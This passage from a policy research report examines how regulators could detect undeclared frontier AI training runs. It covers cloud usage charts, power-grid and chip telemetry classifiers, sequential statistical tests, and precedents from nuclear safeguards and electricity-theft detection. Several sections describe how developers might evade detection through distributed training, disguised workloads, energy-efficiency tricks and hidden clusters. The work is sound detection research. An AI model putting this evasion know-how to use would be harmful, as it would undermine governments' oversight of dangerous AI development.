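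The method would also flag many innocent customers. At 40% utilisation, about 2,700 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in three years, so a chatbot service that kept that many chips busy could trigger an inspection. Seferis and Fist accept this because they think missing a dangerous run is worse than carrying out some unnecessary inspections, and because few companies can afford frontier training.

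### Where the researchers disagree

Researchers agree that finding a run split among providers requires them to share information, but disagree about whether they will. Seferis and Fist think that exchanging the data is technically easy and that the main obstacle is political, since the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. They think providers might share the information before any law required it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less optimistic. They say that a provider might notice parallel splitting from the volume of data its customers exchange and the internet addresses they communicate with, but that this will be hard unless providers share information. They think work on identity checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

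A pooled chart needs much less cooperation, since each provider would contribute only one figure a day. But it is far less sensitive, and its alarms would not show which provider's records to examine first.

The second disagreement is over how well a provider must recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the case for detecting split runs depends on each provider classifying its own workloads reliably, and that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training as something else. Seferis and Fist maintain that rough classification is enough, since their thresholds depend mainly on size. Both can be right, about different stages of detection. A size test would catch a large disguised run, along with many large inference services. An inspector would then need reliable classification or access to the customer's code to tell them apart.

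Whether the method stays useful depends most on whether training methods change. In conventional training, chips exchange about as much data as the size of the model after every step, so they have to be close together. Parshall explains that newer methods such as DiLoCo avoid this by having each "island" of chips train its own copy of the model for several steps before the islands exchange updates. Kryś and colleagues report that such methods often reduce communication by a factor of 500.

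The experiments Seferis and Fist could cite used four servers with eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. Kryś and colleagues note that two startups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have since trained models of about ten billion parameters on chips on different continents, although the models performed worse than others of their size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training, and on standard tests the model matched one trained in a single data centre. These models are still small, but OpenAI and Google have trained frontier models across several data centres.

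Seferis and Fist reply that a thousandfold reduction would still leave a large and regular flow of data. INTELLECT-1, one of the startups' models, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a site sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, would average about 7 gigabits per second, which a provider could easily measure. However, Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably mask the regular pattern, and the volume alone would not prove anything if splitting a run among clouds became normal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* already recommends training across Amazon, Google and Microsoft at once to use cheap spare capacity and avoid outages.

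Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail to detect training that requires almost no communication between its parts. The problem would be worse if each part could also be very small. They recommend that governments watch for such advances, which they think might make verification built into the chips necessary.

These advances do not reduce a run's total compute. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes where developers can put their chips but not how many they need. Parshall found with a simulator that dividing a run among several islands changes the total very little unless there are many islands with little memory and slow connections, though nobody knows the exact overhead at frontier scale. A pooled total of compute use would therefore rise by about the same amount however the parts communicated, which makes it more robust in this respect than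 a method that depends on traffic.

A shift towards smaller runs would weaken both methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which was trained further in reasoning and runs for longer on each question. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems, with little extra compute. Kryś and colleagues write that this later stage of training is particularly well suited to scattered chips. A developer with a strong base model could improve it considerably without raising total compute use enough for any fleet-wide chart to detect.

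### Chips outside the large providers

A developer could also avoid the large providers by spreading a run over many small clusters. The chips in these clusters never enter a provider's total, so neither separate nor pooled charts would help. Ansari describes the most sceptical position on this, that of a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require an unrealistic degree of control over computing in general. Ansari takes the objection seriously and warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

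*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It describes a loophole in MIRI's draft treaty, which would require registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents but originally had no limit on memory. The draft already banned training on a network of smaller clusters, but inspectors who found one could not easily show that it belonged to a network.

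The institute built a simulator that uses published experiments to model larger runs. It then added a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and calculates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of a hidden frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. Both figures depend on extrapolating well beyond any published distributed run.

More sites also mean more people who could reveal the operation. MIRI expects a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and relies on whistleblowers, chip tracking and surprise inspections to find it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also recommends forensic accounting, because someone has to pay for the chips.

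*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if a memory limit were not enough. They could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet service providers could look for suspicious transfers, but a competent developer might evade detection. The last option it lists is to give the search to intelligence agencies.

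## Experiments that detect training from power and chip telemetry

Several research groups have tried to recognise training from a building's power draw or from readings on individual chips. None of them charts total compute use. They look for patterns that last seconds or minutes, which a daily total hides, so their results give some idea of what information a provider loses by keeping only the total.

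### The rhythm of a training run

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at high power, pause together to exchange results, and start again about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds during the pause, and that the draw of a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Chips serving a chatbot have no such shared cycle, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

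The power swing can be measured from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of high-speed grid measurements at the American utility Dominion, which showed a cycle of about 0.4 hertz (one every two and a half seconds). At first the cycle looked like a grid stability problem.

### A simulated data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a power meter on a whole facility could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one using the model in Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). In that model, which draws on published measurements, each training cycle lasts 0.7 to 2 seconds and power falls by about 30% in the pauses, much less than in *EasyRider*.

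One main job took 90% of the simulated facility's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust an existing model, shared the rest. In the comparison case, the main job was inference. Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model and deliberately made it noisy.

The main difficulty is that a training run's rhythm drifts. Each cycle ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip or congested link can change the pace of the whole run for seconds to hours. A standard test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% of runs whose rhythm drifted slightly.

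The solution comes from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. A program cuts five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. It then finds the path through the pieces that follows the strongest frequencies with few changes between them. The score is the average strength along that path, minus a penalty for each change of frequency. The program raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold that 1% of the recordings without a main training run would also pass.

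In tests on 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the tracker detected every undisguised run when the drift was mild and 96% of them when it was most extreme. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Hourly billing figures are thousands of times too coarse for this method.

These results apply to a meter on one building where the run is a large part of the load. The tracker still detected every run when the main job's share of peak power was 20%, but the paper did not test a share close to the 3% that a 10^26 FLOP run adds to a fleet of one million chips.

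### Combining five-minute windows

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce almost three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used an anytime-valid test to combine the windows. Its limit on false alarms holds however long the observer watches and whenever they decide to stop.

The test first compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows that contain no main training run. The p-value is

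p = (1 + number of those windows that score at least as high) / 5,001

A small p-value means the window looks unusually like training. The test converts each window's p-value into a multiplier, e = 1/(2√p), and keeps a running product of the multipliers, starting from 1. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000.

| p-value of the window | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,001 (higher than all 5,000) | 35 |
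| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

The procedure is equivalent to betting one dollar that there is a run and reinvesting all the winnings. If there is no run, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the multiplier then averages exactly 1, so a gambler would have one dollar on average at any later time. The chance of ever reaching 1,000 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, because otherwise gamblers who stopped at that sum would make an average profit from a fair game. This result, called Ville's inequality, limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% over any length of time.

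The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, a rate of 0.15%. The statistical uncertainty (0.05% to 0.44%) includes the guaranteed rate of 0.1%. When a run is present, the test can raise an alarm within ten minutes, because the evidence values of two windows that both score higher than all 5,000 comparison windows multiply to about 1,250.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who disguised their training. The test missed 13% of day-long runs that used the most effective disguise they found, but in experiments with a very small model, that disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result. The extra compute would make the run easier to detect in a provider's total. If the operator added chips to supply it, a 10^26 run would occupy about 63,000 chips instead of 32,500. In a fleet of one million chips with 3% daily variation, the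 CUSUM chart's average detection delay would fall from nine days to about four.

### How the test differs from a CUSUM chart

Taking logarithms turns the running product into a running sum, so the test accumulates evidence much as a CUSUM chart does. But a CUSUM chart resets at zero, whereas the test's sum can fall without limit. When there is no run, the logarithm of the multiplier averages −0.19 per window, and the sum is typically around −56 after one day. If a run began then, the sum would take at least 18 windows, or an hour and a half, to reach the alarm threshold. After 30 days without a run, it would take about 39 hours. The simulations did not show this delay because each run was present from the first window.

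A drawback of the reset is that a CUSUM chart that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, however high its threshold. An observer has to choose between a small chance of ever raising a false alarm and a quick response to a run that starts late. For a provider that expects to monitor its fleet for years, the quick response is more useful.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, show how to add the reset to an anytime-valid test. The detector starts a new test with each reading, as in Lorden's proof, and uses the largest of the tests' products. To compute this, it keeps a single product and raises it to 1 if it is below 1 before applying the next multiplier. Adding the tests' products instead gives a version of the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) explains.

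As with Lorden's tests, a threshold of A guarantees an average of at least A readings between false alarms. A detector with five-minute windows would need a threshold of about 270,000 to limit false alarms to an average of one every 938 days, the figure used for the CUSUM charts above. Even with the highest possible multiplier in every window, it would take four windows to exceed that threshold, so the fastest alarm would take 20 minutes instead of ten.

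The designer of such a detector doesn't need to know the exact distribution of the readings. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed no margin would exceed 80 points and set the average time between false alarms to at least 1,000 games. The detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), these detectors are the first for many problems of this kind to have a proven minimum average time between false alarms.

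This would be useful for total compute use, where a few very large jobs make the distribution irregular, but it would not solve the problem of correlated days. A bet on tomorrow's total is fair only if the multiplier averages at most 1 given everything the observer knows today. If days are correlated and the baseline ignores this, the average is above 1 after a busy day and the guarantee no longer holds. The five-minute test has the same weakness. Kimpson and colleagues assume that windows without a run are independent, and warn that background work lasting for weeks could make false alarms cluster at a real facility.

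### Lawful work with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a regular cycle in power use, and training is not the only possible cause. Kimpson and colleagues checked this with three more elaborate classifiers, all of which separated simulated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried five loads that did not train a model:

- a non-AI program repeating a loop
- inference requests arriving at regular intervals
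- a chip's power controller switching back and forth
- a program that calculated the changes to a model without applying them
- a program that went through every step of training and then discarded the result

Each classifier labelled each of these loads as training at least 97% of the time. In a real data centre, similar alarms could come from running a model on a large batch of test questions, or from servers that only read users' prompts. The paper suggests keeping a list of known innocent frequencies for each facility, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. An inspector would need access to the hardware to draw up the list.

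Some lawful engineering does the opposite and removes the rhythm. Large power swings can damage the grid, so data centre companies have good reason to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software eliminated the pulses from training on a region-scale cluster. If batteries or other energy storage smooth the power, an inspector could place the meter between the storage and the chips. Smoothing would not affect a chart of chip-hours, because it does not change how many chips are working.

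All the facility results are synthetic. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to a real data centre only if its inference resembles the simulated inference. Kimpson and colleagues have not checked this against measurements. They plan to test the method on a real cluster but do not yet have the equipment.

### Why energy is a loose measure of computation

The rhythm does not reveal the size of a run, because a small, permitted training run produces a similar signal to one that crosses a legal threshold. Operators can also make the size harder to infer from total energy use by varying how much energy each operation uses. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much computation an operator could hide this way.

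The energy the meter records over a period is

E = r × C + E₀

where C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation and E₀ is the energy used for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The inspector wants C but measures only E. On Nvidia A100 chips, r ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the cheapest 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the most expensive 32-bit ones. Even for 16-bit operations alone it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19, mainly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. The same energy could therefore pay for a given amount of 16-bit work or for almost twice as much. An idle chip's power draw also varied, from about 60 to 101 watts.

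Suppose the declared work uses a share h of what the chip could do in the period. The energy reading then leaves room for hidden work of up to

h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + (uncertainty in E₀) / (r_hidden × capacity)

as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. Here r_high and r_low are the limits for the declared work, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The paper takes whichever of these two limits is smaller and reports the worst case over all values of h.

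The table shows how this worst case falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. The last column converts it into an approximate run size, assuming that the shares measured on single A100s also hold for a site with 100,000 H100s, which the paper did not test.

| What the inspector knows or assumes (cumulative) | Undetectable share of capacity | Equivalent over 90 days at 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
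| Number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 8.9 × 10^26 operations |
| Energy per operation, from re-running the declared work | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the language-model calculations tested | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Narrower range for idle power | 0.059 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

The first figure can exceed 1 because hidden 8-bit operations could run twice as fast as the declared 16-bit ones. It is conservative largely because it is based on the measured hidden operations that used the least energy. These multiplied zeros and would train nothing, and excluding them accounts for the large fall between the second and third rows.

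The lower figures depend on checks that are not available today. Re-running the declared work gives a reliable comparison only if the inspector knows how fast the operator's chips ran, and no current method can establish this from outside. Without that knowledge, the undetectable share stays close to 1. If the last column is roughly right, an inspector at such a site could not rule out a 10^26 run from energy alone with today's methods. With every check in place, the inspector could rule out a 10^26 run but not a 10^25 one.

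These limits apply when an operator is trying to cheat. Even for an honest fleet, energy use would be a worse input for a CUSUM chart than chip-hours, because a change in number format or workload mix could easily move the energy total by more than the 3% that a large run would add.

### Recognising training on individual chips

A monitor on a single chip does not have to pick one job out of a large total. Rahman and Tajdari built their classifier from 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip, with readings once a second. They summarised each 30-second stretch in 166 numbers, such as the average power, its variability and how closely it followed its value a few seconds earlier. A random forest, in which hundreds of decision trees vote, then classified each stretch.

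The classifier first decides whether the work is AI, and then whether it is training or inference. For the second decision, Rahman and Tajdari removed the absolute levels of power and memory use and kept the measures of shape and timing. Levels are not enough because inference can resemble training. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 workloads that were not training had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic within the range typical of training. A provider that weighted chip-hours by how hard each chip worked could therefore easily mistake a change in inference for training.

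The classifier missed 1.1% of training and mislabelled about 3% of other work. It was more than 99% accurate on each of the nine chip models when it had learned only from the other eight. Accuracy was lower on kinds of disguised training it had not seen, and fell to 43% in the hardest case. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight chips at a time and did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is one of the most common workloads in a commercial cloud. They also assumed that nobody could falsify the counters.

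An inspector who doesn't trust the counters could clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this on one Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. The drop occurs because the speed of the chip's memory limits this step. Fitting and guarding such a sensor requires physical access to the hardware, which would be expensive across a large fleet.

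*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of sensor but needed no examples of training. The monitor learned what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the data are consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour while the chip is serving users.

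As with a CUSUM chart on total use, an alarm means that something differs from the baseline, and the cause may have nothing to do with training. Non-AI work that the operator had not declared kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The baseline is also hard to get right. When Kimpson left idle periods out of it, the monitor was in alarm for almost all the time the chip was idle. With a baseline recorded on one day, the monitor flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Some mistakes in the baseline meant that the monitor raised no alarm during real training, so Kimpson recommends testing it regularly with work that the inspector knows to be training.

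### Charting the chips that appear to be training

A provider could combine the two approaches by classifying the work on each chip and charting the number of chips that appear to be training. Suppose one million chips are busy with other work and an undeclared run starts on another 32,500. Total use would rise by 3.25%, but at the error rates in Rahman and Tajdari, the number of chips classified as training would roughly double, from about 30,600 to 62,700.

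The chart would also detect a customer who switched 32,500 chips from inference to training. Total use would stay the same, but the number of flagged chips would rise by about 31,000.

Lawful training makes the signal much weaker. If half of the million chips were already training models, the classifier would flag about 510,000 chips before the undeclared run started, and the run would raise that number by only about 6%. The provider would have to subtract declared runs, as it would for a chart of total use, but many runs below the reporting threshold would remain in the count. No study has measured how much the number of training chips varies from day to day, so the detection delay is unknown.

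A CUSUM chart can also track the pattern of power use instead of the amount. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues charted for grid operators an index of how synchronised power use was across sites. In theory the index is 0.33 when three sites are unrelated, but its normal value was 0.52, partly because the sites' cooling systems ran on similar cycles. The baseline therefore had to come from data, as it would for total use.

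Charting the number of chips flagged as training would preserve much of the privacy of a fleet total, because the provider could classify the work itself and report one figure a day. The provider would need readings from every chip, though, and the figure would not show whether the flagged chips were training one large model or many small ones. To decide whether a run had crossed a legal threshold, an inspector would still need records of traffic between machines or of each customer's use.

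## Decades of practice: nuclear material accounting and hidden electricity use

Nuclear inspectors have a problem much like finding an undeclared training run in a provider's total compute use. They look for a small, lasting discrepancy in a large flow of material, and whoever causes it may be trying to hide it. Statisticians have studied CUSUM charts for this purpose since at least the early 1980s. In *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, Markin and Shipley (1982) compared the CUSUM chart, which the field calls Page's test, with other sequential tests by how long each took to detect a loss and how likely each was to detect a sudden one.

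Electricity companies search for hidden loads by checking whether the energy entering part of the network matches the energy that customers' meters record there.

### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Reprocessing plants are especially difficult to check. They dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, which then moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid, so inspectors can't count it item by item. They compare how much plutonium the plant should contain with how much it does contain:

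material unaccounted for = starting inventory + inputs − outputs − final inventory

Plutonium is conserved, so the material unaccounted for would be zero if nobody had removed any and every measurement were perfect. Measurement errors make this figure positive in some periods and negative in others. Inspectors estimate the standard deviation of these errors by testing the instruments, and the accounting system raises an alarm when the material unaccounted for exceeds two to three standard deviations.

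The IAEA's unit of concern is a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) gives the international goals as a 95% chance of detecting a loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both goals with one material balance, the loss must be at least 3.3 standard deviations. The alarm limit has to be 1.65 standard deviations above zero to keep false alarms to 5%, and the loss has to be another 1.65 above the limit to be detected 95% of the time.

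Large plants can't meet these goals by accounting alone. Burr and colleagues consider a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 0.3% of throughput, or 24 kg. The smallest loss it could detect with 95% probability is 3.3 × 24, or about 79 kg, which is almost ten significant quantities (the paper prints 92 kg rather than 79).

A very large cloud fleet would be in a similar position. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 0.08% of a year's chip-days in a fleet of ten million chips, and 8 kg is 0.1% of this plant's yearly throughput. If the fleet's total varied by 3% a day, independently from day to day, its yearly total would vary by about 0.16%, compared with the plant's 0.3%. In both cases, the inspector is looking for an amount smaller than one standard deviation of the yearly figure. Plants that miss the detection goals have to accept additional measures, such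 as the separate monitoring of the chemical process at Japan's Rokkasho plant.

### Sudden and slow diversion

Inspectors call the removal of nuclear material "diversion". Diversion is abrupt if it happens within a day or so, and protracted if small amounts are taken over many months. The best test for detecting abrupt diversion is poor at detecting protracted diversion, and vice versa.

Traditionally, a plant drew up its main balance once a year, after a partial shutdown and clean-out that left most of the material in easily measured forms. Near-real-time accounting adds balances every few days or weeks while the plant is running. Burr, Bonner and colleagues report in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* that a single yearly test is more likely than frequent testing to detect slow diversion over the year, but frequent testing is much more likely to detect diversion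 that takes place within a day.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a plant draws up 12 monthly balances whose errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year. It can add up the balances and test the total once, or test each month separately. Monthly testing creates 12 opportunities for a false alarm, so the alarm limit has to be 2.63 standard deviations for each month, compared with 1.65 for a single test of the total.

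| Loss, in standard deviations of one monthly balance | Chance of detection, one yearly test | Chance of detection, 12 monthly tests |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4, spread evenly over the year | 95% | 44% |
| 4.3, all in one month | 34% | 95% |

Adding up 12 monthly figures makes a slow loss easier to detect, because the loss accumulates while the errors partly cancel. A sudden loss becomes harder to detect, because the total also includes the errors from the other 11 months.

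Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, describe a more general result. If a diverter with a fixed amount to remove chooses the hardest pattern to detect, the inspector's best response is to test the overall balance and ignore the intermediate ones. This test gives the highest detection probability an inspector can guarantee against every pattern, but it produces a result only at the end of the period. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the most timely.

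Timeliness matters because inspectors want to find a diversion before the material becomes a weapon. The IAEA defines "conversion time" as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb (*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The corresponding deadline for an undeclared training run is the day it finishes. A yearly test of total compute use would miss that deadline for most runs, even if it were the most sensitive test available.

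Burr, Bonner and colleagues point out that yearly decisions are also less likely to catch a plant that diverts half a significant quantity late in one year and half early in the next, because each yearly balance contains only half the loss. A CUSUM chart that runs continuously avoids this problem.

### Page's test on 60 balances

Avenhaus and colleagues calculated how well several tests would work at a model reprocessing plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. The plant drew up a plutonium balance every five working days, 60 in all, each with a standard deviation of 4 kg. Every test had a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the 300 days.

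They applied the CUSUM chart to the balances themselves and, separately, to the difference between each balance and the value predicted from earlier balances. The second method, like charting forecast errors for a fleet, helps because the balances are correlated. The final inventory of one period is the starting inventory of the next, so an error in measuring it affects both. An instrument that reads slightly high also does so in every period until someone recalibrates it.

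The table gives the chance of detecting a total loss of 50 kg.

| Pattern of loss | Chart of original balances | Chart of balances minus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Two blocks of six periods, the first starting in period 10 | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| Evenly over 40 periods, starting in period 21 | 9.4% | 99.9% |
| Evenly over 40 periods, starting in period 1 | 9.4% | 99.8% |
| Evenly over all 60 periods | 9.3% | 5.3% |

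When the loss started after a period of normal operation, the second chart was reliable and fairly quick. For the two blocks, the alarm came on average in period 14, about 20 working days after the first loss. For the slower loss that started in period 21, it came after about 50 working days, when roughly a quarter of the material was gone.

In the third row, the loss was present from the first balance, so the predictions treated it as part of normal operation. The chart raised its alarm in period 49 or 50 on average, after the loss had stopped in period 40. It did so only because it was two-sided and reacted to the balances returning to their true level. In the last row, the loss never stopped, and the chance of an alarm was almost the same as the chance of a false one.

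A provider would have this problem if it started a chart while an undeclared run was already under way. The run would be part of the baseline, and a chart that detects only rises would not signal when the run ended. Baseline data should therefore come from a period that the provider or an inspector has checked by other means.

The chart of original balances has the opposite strengths. When a 500 kg loss was spread evenly over all 60 periods, that chart detected it 94.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the chart that used predictions. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore recommend combining two tests, one on the running total of the original balances and one on the balances minus predictions. They warn against using many tests at once, because the false alarms would get out of control. Burr, Bonner and colleagues suggest instead pairing two CUSUM charts, one with a large allowance and a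 low threshold to catch sudden losses, and one with a small allowance and a high threshold to catch slow losses. A cloud provider could use the same pair to detect both full-size training runs and runs stretched over a year.

Better calibration would help more than any choice of test. The standard deviation of the overall balance for the 300 days was 154 kg, mostly because the same calibration errors persisted throughout. If the plant recalibrated its instruments after every balance, and systematic errors in measuring the inventory were negligible, the standard deviation would be 20.8 kg. The loss that a single overall test could detect with 95% probability would then fall from about 508 kg to 68 kg.

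Like a calibration error, a wrong forecast of a cloud fleet's growth shifts every day's reading in the same direction, so more days of data do not average it out.

### Near-real-time accounting in a working plant

Designers at Los Alamos, including Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980), proposed near-real-time accounting for large future plants. In practice, this has involved compromises. Burr, Hamada and colleagues explain that Britain's THORP reprocessing plant drew up full balances less often than once a week because staff measured plutonium concentrations infrequently. Between these, it drew up approximate balances about once a day. Sensors in the tanks measured the volume and density of the liquid, and a formula estimated the plutonium from the density.

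These daily estimates would not change if someone replaced plutonium solution with another liquid of the same density. If the swap took place within a day, plutonium concentrations further along the process could return to normal before the next monthly measurement. A count of busy chips is a similar proxy for the amount of training.

Burr, Hamada and colleagues also simulated a plant with 13 tanks and other vessels, and kept CUSUM charts for each vessel and for the overall balance. They set the thresholds for a 5% chance of a false alarm per year. The daily standard deviation was about 0.70 units for the overall balance but only 0.04 for the readings at the plant's input, so a loss at the input was far easier to detect there. As in Chan's simulations, a rule based on the highest of the 14 running sums worked better for a loss at one vessel, while a rule based on their average worked better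 for a loss spread over all of them.

All these results come from calculations and simulations. Avenhaus and colleagues also assume that the plant operator's figures are honest, but an inspector can't assume that. Inspectors therefore remeasure a sample of the operator's items with their own portable instruments. They investigate any item where the two results differ by more than about three standard deviations, which should happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. An outside inspectorate that received daily totals from a cloud provider would need a comparable check.

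### The false-alarm target and what follows an alarm

Safeguards studies usually limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% a year for the whole sequence of tests. Avenhaus and colleagues did not use the average time between false alarms because the inspectorate has to state at regular intervals that no material is missing, and an average over an unlimited future does not fit that duty.

The CUSUM chart in the earlier calculations has a 32% chance of a false alarm in the first year, well above the 5% limit. If daily totals were independent, meeting that limit would require an average of about 7,100 days (19 years) between false alarms, instead of 938. By Siegmund's formula, the delay in detecting a rise of one standard deviation would then grow from about 10 days to 14. For a 10^26 run in a fleet of ten million chips with 3% variation, it would grow from 217 days to about 490.

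After an alarm at a nuclear plant, inspectors carry out follow-up procedures, such as looking for mistakes in how the plant collected its data, before they reach any conclusion about diversion. Avenhaus and colleagues noted in 1985 that no generally accepted set of these procedures existed. More detailed records have since made alarms easier to resolve. If the overall balance shows a loss, inspectors can examine individual tanks and transfers to see where the discrepancy arose, and frequent balances help them narrow down when.

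A compute regulator could proceed in a similar order, checking the provider's meters first and then regional totals. At the last step, though, a nuclear inspector can have the plant shut down, its equipment cleaned out and the material measured. Chip-hours leave nothing to measure, so a compute regulator would depend on logs the provider had kept.

### Stolen electricity

Material balances work only at plants that inspectors know about. Burr, Bonner and colleagues write that after the discovery of an undeclared nuclear facility in the early 1990s, safeguards expanded to include searches for undeclared activity across whole countries. Hidden clusters of AI chips pose the same problem, and one way to look for them is through the electricity grid.

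The best precedent is in British Columbia, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year in the early 2010s, according to Parshall. BC Hydro, the province's main electric utility, installed about 9,000 measuring devices across its network and compared the energy flowing into each part with the total on customers' meters. Some energy is always lost as heat in wires and transformers, but a gap larger than these losses would explain suggested that somebody was taking unmetered power. Readings at several levels of the network helped narrow down where. Parshall reports that theft eventually fell by more than 80%.

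The individual loads were small. Parshall estimates from police seizures that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. That agrees with the total of 850 gigawatt-hours a year, which averages 24 kilowatts per site. Sixteen H100 chips with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts.

Other utilities have looked for customers with unusual electricity use. Parshall describes how Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later sued over the practice. In 2018, the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found home cryptocurrency mines by watching for lasting jumps in use, much as a CUSUM chart does. Malaysia's national utility detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. These cases show that utilities can find loads of this size, but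 a count of thefts does not include any innocent customers who came under suspicion.

The method used in British Columbia works because thieves bypass the meter. A developer who pays for the electricity leaves no gap between what the network delivers and what the meters record. Parshall therefore relies on different evidence to detect hidden chips that have their own meter.

### Searching for hidden clusters

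Parshall considers someone who trains a model on many small groups of chips outside any registered data centre. The search for these chips uses each electricity customer's average load and load factor (the average load divided by the peak load). Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, whereas chips that train around the clock have one close to 1.

Few buildings use that much electricity so steadily. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 average more than 25 kilowatts. In a sample of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. This was a convenience sample, but the share was close to zero in a nationally representative model of American buildings. Inspectors could visit every such building. A developer could lower the load factor by running the chips only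 half the time, but would then need twice as many chips.

A careful developer would hide the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes the host's average load would have to be at least five times that of the chips, because chips using a larger share of the site's electricity would be noticeable. About 235,000 American sites could hide a group of 16 chips. Meter readings would not show which sites did, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random.

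The number of visits needed depends on how many groups of chips there are to find. If m of the possible hosts contain chips and inspectors visit a fraction f of all possible hosts, the chance of missing every group is about (1 − f)^m. With 131 groups, visiting 2.3% of the hosts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table gives Parshall's estimates for finding one group of 16 chips within two years. Parshall assumes the developer has enough memory at each site and inspectors never overlook chips at the hosts they visit. In the last column, the developer picks hosts much larger than necessary.

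| Size of run | Groups of 16 chips needed | Inspections per year | Inspections per year, larger hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
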